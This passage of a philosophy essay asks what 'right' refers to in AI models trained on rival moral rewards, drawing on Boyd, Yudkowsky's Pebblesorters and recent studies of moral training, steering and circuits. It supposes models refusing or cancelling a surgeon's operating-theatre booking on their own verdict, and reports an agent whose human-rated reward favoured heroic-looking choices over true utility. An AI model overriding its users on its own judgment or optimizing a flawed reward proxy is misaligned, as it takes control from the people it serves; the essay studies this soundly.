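| What "right" refers to | Mistakes by the C-model | Mistakes by the D-model |
|---|---|---|
| C for the C-model, D for the D-model | 0 | 0 |
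| C for both | 0 | 15 |
| D for both | 15 | 0 |
| G for both | 13 | 10 |

The first row follows from the theory that Horgan and Timmons attribute to Boyd, if the reward is what regulates a model's word. The models are then like Oscar and his double, and on the 15 acts where their verdicts differ, they are talking about different things. If the developer retrains the D-model to approve of the surgeon's plan, she is changing what its word refers to rather than correcting a mistake, much as someone might switch a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit. She may still have an excellent reason to do it. When she asks whether the plan is right, she is asking about the property that her own word refers to. If that property is C, the D-model answers a different question, and she wouldn't notice on the 85 acts out of 100 where the answers match.

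Boyd might not accept that a reward is enough to fix reference. The C-model's verdicts do become truer of C during training, probably more reliably than any human community's have. But in Boyd's examples people also revise their methods as they learn, and a model can't revise a fixed reward. Naturalists who appeal to convergence would ask whether the two models would agree if they kept inquiring, but the models won't agree as long as their rewards don't change.

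In the other rows, the models' words share a referent, either because both inherited it from English or because a reference magnet attracts both. For each of the 15 acts they disagree about, one of the models is mistaken, and the developer can't correct the mistakes without finding out what is right. She can't just train one model to copy the other. In the last row, training the D-model to match the C-model would raise the D-model's mistakes from 10 to 13. She also can't rely on the models' agreement, since 4 of their 85 shared verdicts are false.

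Theories on which a word's normative role fixes its reference give the same result only if "right" has that role in a model. When Williams's Sally judges an act wrong, she blames whoever did it. A program that only prints "wrong" beside a treatment plan may be closer to Eklund's Martians, who sort acts into thgir and not thgir without recommending anything. A model that acts on its verdicts, for example by refusing to book an operating theatre for the surgeon, comes closer to giving the word its full role, though it isn't clear that any model resents anyone. A role theorist could reply that the people who read the program's output supply the rest of the role, as the bank does when it treats a 550 as a reason to refuse Lucie a mortgage.

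If the models act on their verdicts, they can conflict whatever their words refer to, as when one books the operating theatre and the other cancels the booking. Expressivists understand the quarrel between Ruth and Otto in this way, but their account applies to the models only if the models are *for* or *against* the operation, and a model may tend to cancel bookings without being against it. On their view, correcting the D-model means changing what it favours. The developer can sincerely call its verdict mistaken, but in doing so she expresses her own attitude to the operation.

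Elliott and Isserow would look instead for contradictory beliefs about what there is most reason to do. The developer rewarded the two models only for their use of "right", so "reason" may still work the same way in both. If models have beliefs, she could test for a contradiction by asking each model whether the surgeon has most reason to operate. If both answer no, the C-model's verdict that the killing is right matters much less.

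All of these positions allow a hospital to refuse to install the C-model because its verdict on the surgeon appals the staff. The positions differ over what the staff could say to another hospital that has installed it. If "right" has one referent, the staff can say that the other hospital's model is mistaken. If it has two, they can only say that the other hospital is using the wrong concept, and Dasgupta would deny that any choice between such concepts is correct.

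### Yudkowsky on "right"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for warning that a powerful AI might not share human values, argued in a series of online essays in 2008 that "right" names one fixed standard. This is roughly the standard that humans would apply if they had worked out everything they care about, including life, happiness, fairness and freedom, and how to weigh these against each other. If somebody altered humans so that they approved of murder, murder would not become right, because "right" as we use it now would still name the old standard.

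Yudkowsky invented the Pebblesorters to show what his view implies about other minds. They care above all about piling pebbles into correct heaps. They accept a heap of 7 and reject a heap of 8, and they have fought wars over difficult cases. They have never noticed that the correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles. Some of them are confident that any sufficiently intelligent machine would build only correct heaps. On Yudkowsky's view, they care about something other than what is right, which needs a different word, so they aren't disagreeing with us about morality. We could accept everything they say about heaps without giving up any of our own values. An AI with a standard of its own is in the same position. More intelligence would make it better at meeting that standard but would not tend to bring the standard closer to ours.

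This resembles the first row of the table, except that Yudkowsky makes clear why a model that makes no mistakes can still be a catastrophe. If the developer wanted a machine that does what is right, and "right" refers to C, then she built the wrong machine when she built the D-model. She needs to fix her own engineering and doesn't have to persuade the D-model of anything.

Horgan and Timmons would say that this is conceptual relativism again. The Pebblesorters are a poor test of the charge, because heaps of pebbles have so little to do with morality that hardly anyone would feel the Pebblesorters were contradicting us. Otto's people are a much better test, because they think about one another's well-being. Most philosophers' first reaction is that Otto's people and we disagree about what is right, and Yudkowsky has to deny this. It is harder still to treat a model that learned "right" from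 English text as an alien with its own word, because it got the word from us and people who ask it what is right expect an answer to that question.

The account also needs human beings to share a standard. Two people can disagree about what is right if they have different beliefs about the same standard, as two beginners can disagree about the rules of chess. The beginners can look up the rules, but someone who knew everything about insects might still be unsure how much their suffering matters, and might find several ways of extending her present values equally faithful to them. If people like Putnam and Nozick would extend their values in different directions, "right" may refer to one standard for Putnam and another for Nozick, and Yudkowsky would have to say that they were never arguing about the same thing.

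### Models trained on rival standards

Researchers have begun to train models on different moral standards. Their experiments measure which acts a model chooses or labels as right, and sometimes which parts of the model produce the answer, but not what the model's words refer to. The same 100 verdicts fit every row of the table, so getting from how a word is used to what it refers to requires a metasemantic theory, which no experiment of this kind can supply. The experiments do show how much real models differ from the idealized pair in the toy case.

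Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained language models to play the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The deontological reward penalized a model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. The utilitarian reward was the two players' total payoff. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate every time, and kept cooperating in other games where this lowered the total payoff.

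In the training game, cooperating and maximizing the total payoff always went together, so a model that tracked either one would have earned the same reward. The developers meant to install a version of C and got something simpler. If regulation fixes reference, then what the model refers to depends on which property regulated its choices. The total payoff determined the reward, but the model's choices followed cooperation. Boyd's condition seems to favour cooperation, because the model's choices in new games did not even approximately track the total payoff.

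*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a related experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which learned from examples of the choices that a particular kind of player would make. One kind was purely selfish. The other, which economists call *homo moralis*, also gives weight to what would happen if everybody acted as it does. Its utility from doing x when its partner does y is:

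u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

Here π is the player's own payoff and κ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on the moral perspective. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4. Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 4(1 − κ) + κ, or 4 − 3κ. So the player cooperates if κ is greater than 1/3.

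A developer could use this formula to train a hundred models, with κ running from 0 to 0.99. They would be something like the row of slightly different planets that a critic of Merli might imagine. Against a partner who cooperates, however, the hundred models would show only two patterns of behaviour, one for κ up to 0.33 and the other for κ from 0.34. Nobody could tell from these choices which of the hundred standards had regulated a given model. Researchers could distinguish more of the models by changing the payoffs, but models with close enough values of κ would make the same choices in any practical test.

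The closest thing so far to Ruth and Otto is in *MoralReason* (An and Du 2025). An and Du took 680 dilemmas about which people disagree, each with two possible acts, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what the act would show about a person's character. The three theories divided over the acts in 171 dilemmas, about a quarter. In one of these, an enemy soldier is too badly wounded to fight but will soon recover. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, and the other two were to refuse. In one of the dilemmas where the theories did not divide, a police officer faces an armed abuser who is threatening to kill his victim, and the answer under all three was to shoot.

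An and Du then trained a separate copy of one small model, Qwen3-4B, for each theory on 119 of the divided dilemmas. A copy earned 3 points for choosing the act its theory favoured, and lost 1 for choosing the other act or 3 for giving no clear answer. It also earned up to 2 points for using words from a list associated with the theory. They tested the copies on 50 divided dilemmas not used in training, with a prompt that mentioned no moral theory.

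| Score for agreement with | Before training | Best score after training on that theory |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The utilitarian copy clearly learned something that carried over to new dilemmas. The deontological copy did so less well. Its score peaked halfway through training and then fell. Training for virtue ethics brought no improvement. The scores overstate the differences, because An and Du rescale each copy's agreement with the three theories to add up to 1. A score of 0.964 therefore doesn't mean that the copy gave the utilitarian answer 96% of the time. They also report the best score each copy reached on the test dilemmas at any point, which favours chance peaks. Because the training directly rewarded Kantian vocabulary, a copy's use of it is poor evidence that it reasons like a Kantian.

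These copies first learned from the same text, and they differ because of a short course of training on 119 examples. If their words refer at all, "right" most plausibly still refers to the same thing in both. We wouldn't say that two weeks of lectures on Kant had changed what a student's word "right" refers to. A causal theorist can agree, since the student still belongs to the community she learned the word from. But this defence gets weaker with more training, and it assumes that the model still belongs to our community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open.

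Rewards can also go wrong because of the people who give them. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes self-driving agents trained to follow particular ethical theories using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's behaviour, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the system learns to earn high predicted ratings. The method failed for the utilitarian agent because raters rewarded choices that looked heroic rather than those with the best outcomes. As a result, the predicted rating stopped improving while the true utility of the agent's choices fell. Without the human ratings, the agent became accurate again.

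If a word refers to whatever regulates its use, and the agent labelled its own manoeuvres "right", its word would refer to apparent heroism, which nobody intended. Boyd can compare this to people mistakenly calling iron pyrites "gold", since the researchers had an exact measure of utility that could reveal the mistake, as an assayer's test does. Outside such experiments, developers have no exact measure of goodness, and the raters may be the closest thing they have to assayers.

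### What shapes the verdicts of existing models

Companies don't usually train their models on a single moral theory, but their models still differ. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six providers to rate how wrong the behaviour was in each of 116 short scenes, from 0 to 4. The scenes came from a survey of a representative sample of Americans, so he could compare the models with people. The scenes draw on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few types. For example, a boy who laughs at an amputee violates care, and an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty.

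Most models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. Models from the same provider tended to be similar, and OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty. For almost every provider, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. All of these models are now out of date, and Kirgis says he can't tell which stage of training produced the differences. The similarity among models from the same provider fits the suggestion that the differences came from the later stage, in which companies reward some answers over others.

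Americans also differ over loyalty and authority, roughly along political lines, but few people think that conservatives and liberals mean different things by "wrong". Someone who treats each provider's models as a small Moral Twin Earth, with its own moral subject matter, needs a reason not to say the same about voters. One possible reason is that conservatives and liberals can change one another's minds, whereas two companies' models have no shared practice of argument through which they could correct each other.

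Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, studied how closely models' moral judgments match people's, including where people disagree. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people describe something they have done and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each dilemma, they compared the share of readers who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The shares were close when almost all the readers agreed. When the readers split about evenly, the models often settled on one verdict, and the shares differed by about 34 percentage points for OpenAI's models. The models also appealed to fewer values. Their ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common.

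If a model inherits the reference of "wrong" from English speakers, it inherits it from people who apply the word in conflicting ways. Russo and colleagues show that a model's use can be more uniform than theirs. This doesn't prevent inheritance, since one person's use is also more uniform than a community's. But a popular model talks to far more people than any one person does, and its use of the word could affect theirs. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines whether a deontological and a utilitarian chatbot can change people's moral inclinations, and whether such changes last for weeks. If they do, then on a causal theory the models could help regulate the word they inherited.

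In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of two models of similar size, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For each moral foundation, they found a direction in a model's internal space by comparing its activity on scenes of that type with its activity on other scenes. They then checked these directions against Reddit posts that people had sorted by foundation. Both models separated most of the foundations in much the way people do, but fairness was clearly separate in Qwen and hardly separate in Llama. Pushing a model's activity along a direction changed its answers to a moral questionnaire, so the directions affect a model's output as well as reflecting it.

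If Bentham and Thomson were both talking about wrongness despite their different methods, as Schroeder thinks, then differences in how the two models are organized inside seem even less likely to make "fair" refer to different things in each.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, found that researchers can easily misjudge what such directions do. In three models they built one direction for Kantian deontology and one for utilitarianism, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory. Telling a model to reason as a Kantian raised its Kantian score and lowered its utilitarian one, and telling it to reason as a utilitarian did the reverse. Pushing the model along either direction moved both scores the same way. With the stronger push, between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for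 word. Both directions mostly encoded a request to apply some ethical theory, rather than a particular one. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so its failure with the moral theories isn't just a fault in the method.

Instructions raise another difficulty for applying the Moral Twin Earth argument to models. A person can't adopt a different moral practice just because somebody asks, but one sentence can turn a model's utilitarian answers into Kantian ones. A model may therefore have no single practice of using moral terms for consequentialist or deontological properties to regulate. A causal theorist could reply that only the model's answers without such instructions count, and that with them it is like an anthropologist reporting what other people call right. But companies routinely give their models instructions that users never see, so it isn't obvious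 which answers would count as the model's own.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether models have components specifically for moral verdicts. They studied 14 models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models completed phrases such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". The researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on the matching phrase about *comforting* the child, and measured how much the verdict changed. They identified ten components in each model that seemed to govern its moral verdicts.

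They then tested the same ten components on new pairs of phrases, which five people had sorted without knowing what the study was about. Some pairs concerned prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party. The ten components accounted for as large a share of the effect in these pairs as in the moral ones, with a ratio of 1.00 between the two shares, or 0.90 when the word "morally" was missing. On a separate collection of moral scenarios, removing the ten reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable acts by more than a third, compared with at most 3% for ten components chosen at random. Smaller features that looked moral mostly detected the word "morally". They became active when a neutral phrase ended with it and were almost inactive when a moral phrase ended with "typically".

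When the researchers asked which kind of standard was at stake in a phrase, the models' answers still matched the human sorters' between 81% and 92% of the time. But the kind of standard had only a slight effect on the verdict. This helps explain why Yu and colleagues could find separate directions for the moral foundations. A model can represent an act as a matter of care and still reach its verdict by the process it uses for bad manners.

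The result matters most to philosophers who think that normative role fixes reference, because they usually say this only about words with real authority, not about words like "rude". If a model reaches "wrong" and "rude" by the same route, its internal workings are no evidence that "wrong" has the special role that is supposed to guarantee a shared referent. They don't rule out such a role either, since people may also judge thefts and bad manners with the same parts of the brain. A role theorist needs evidence about conduct, such as whether a model that calls an act wrong also refuses to do it, and whether it refuses more firmly than when it calls the act rude.
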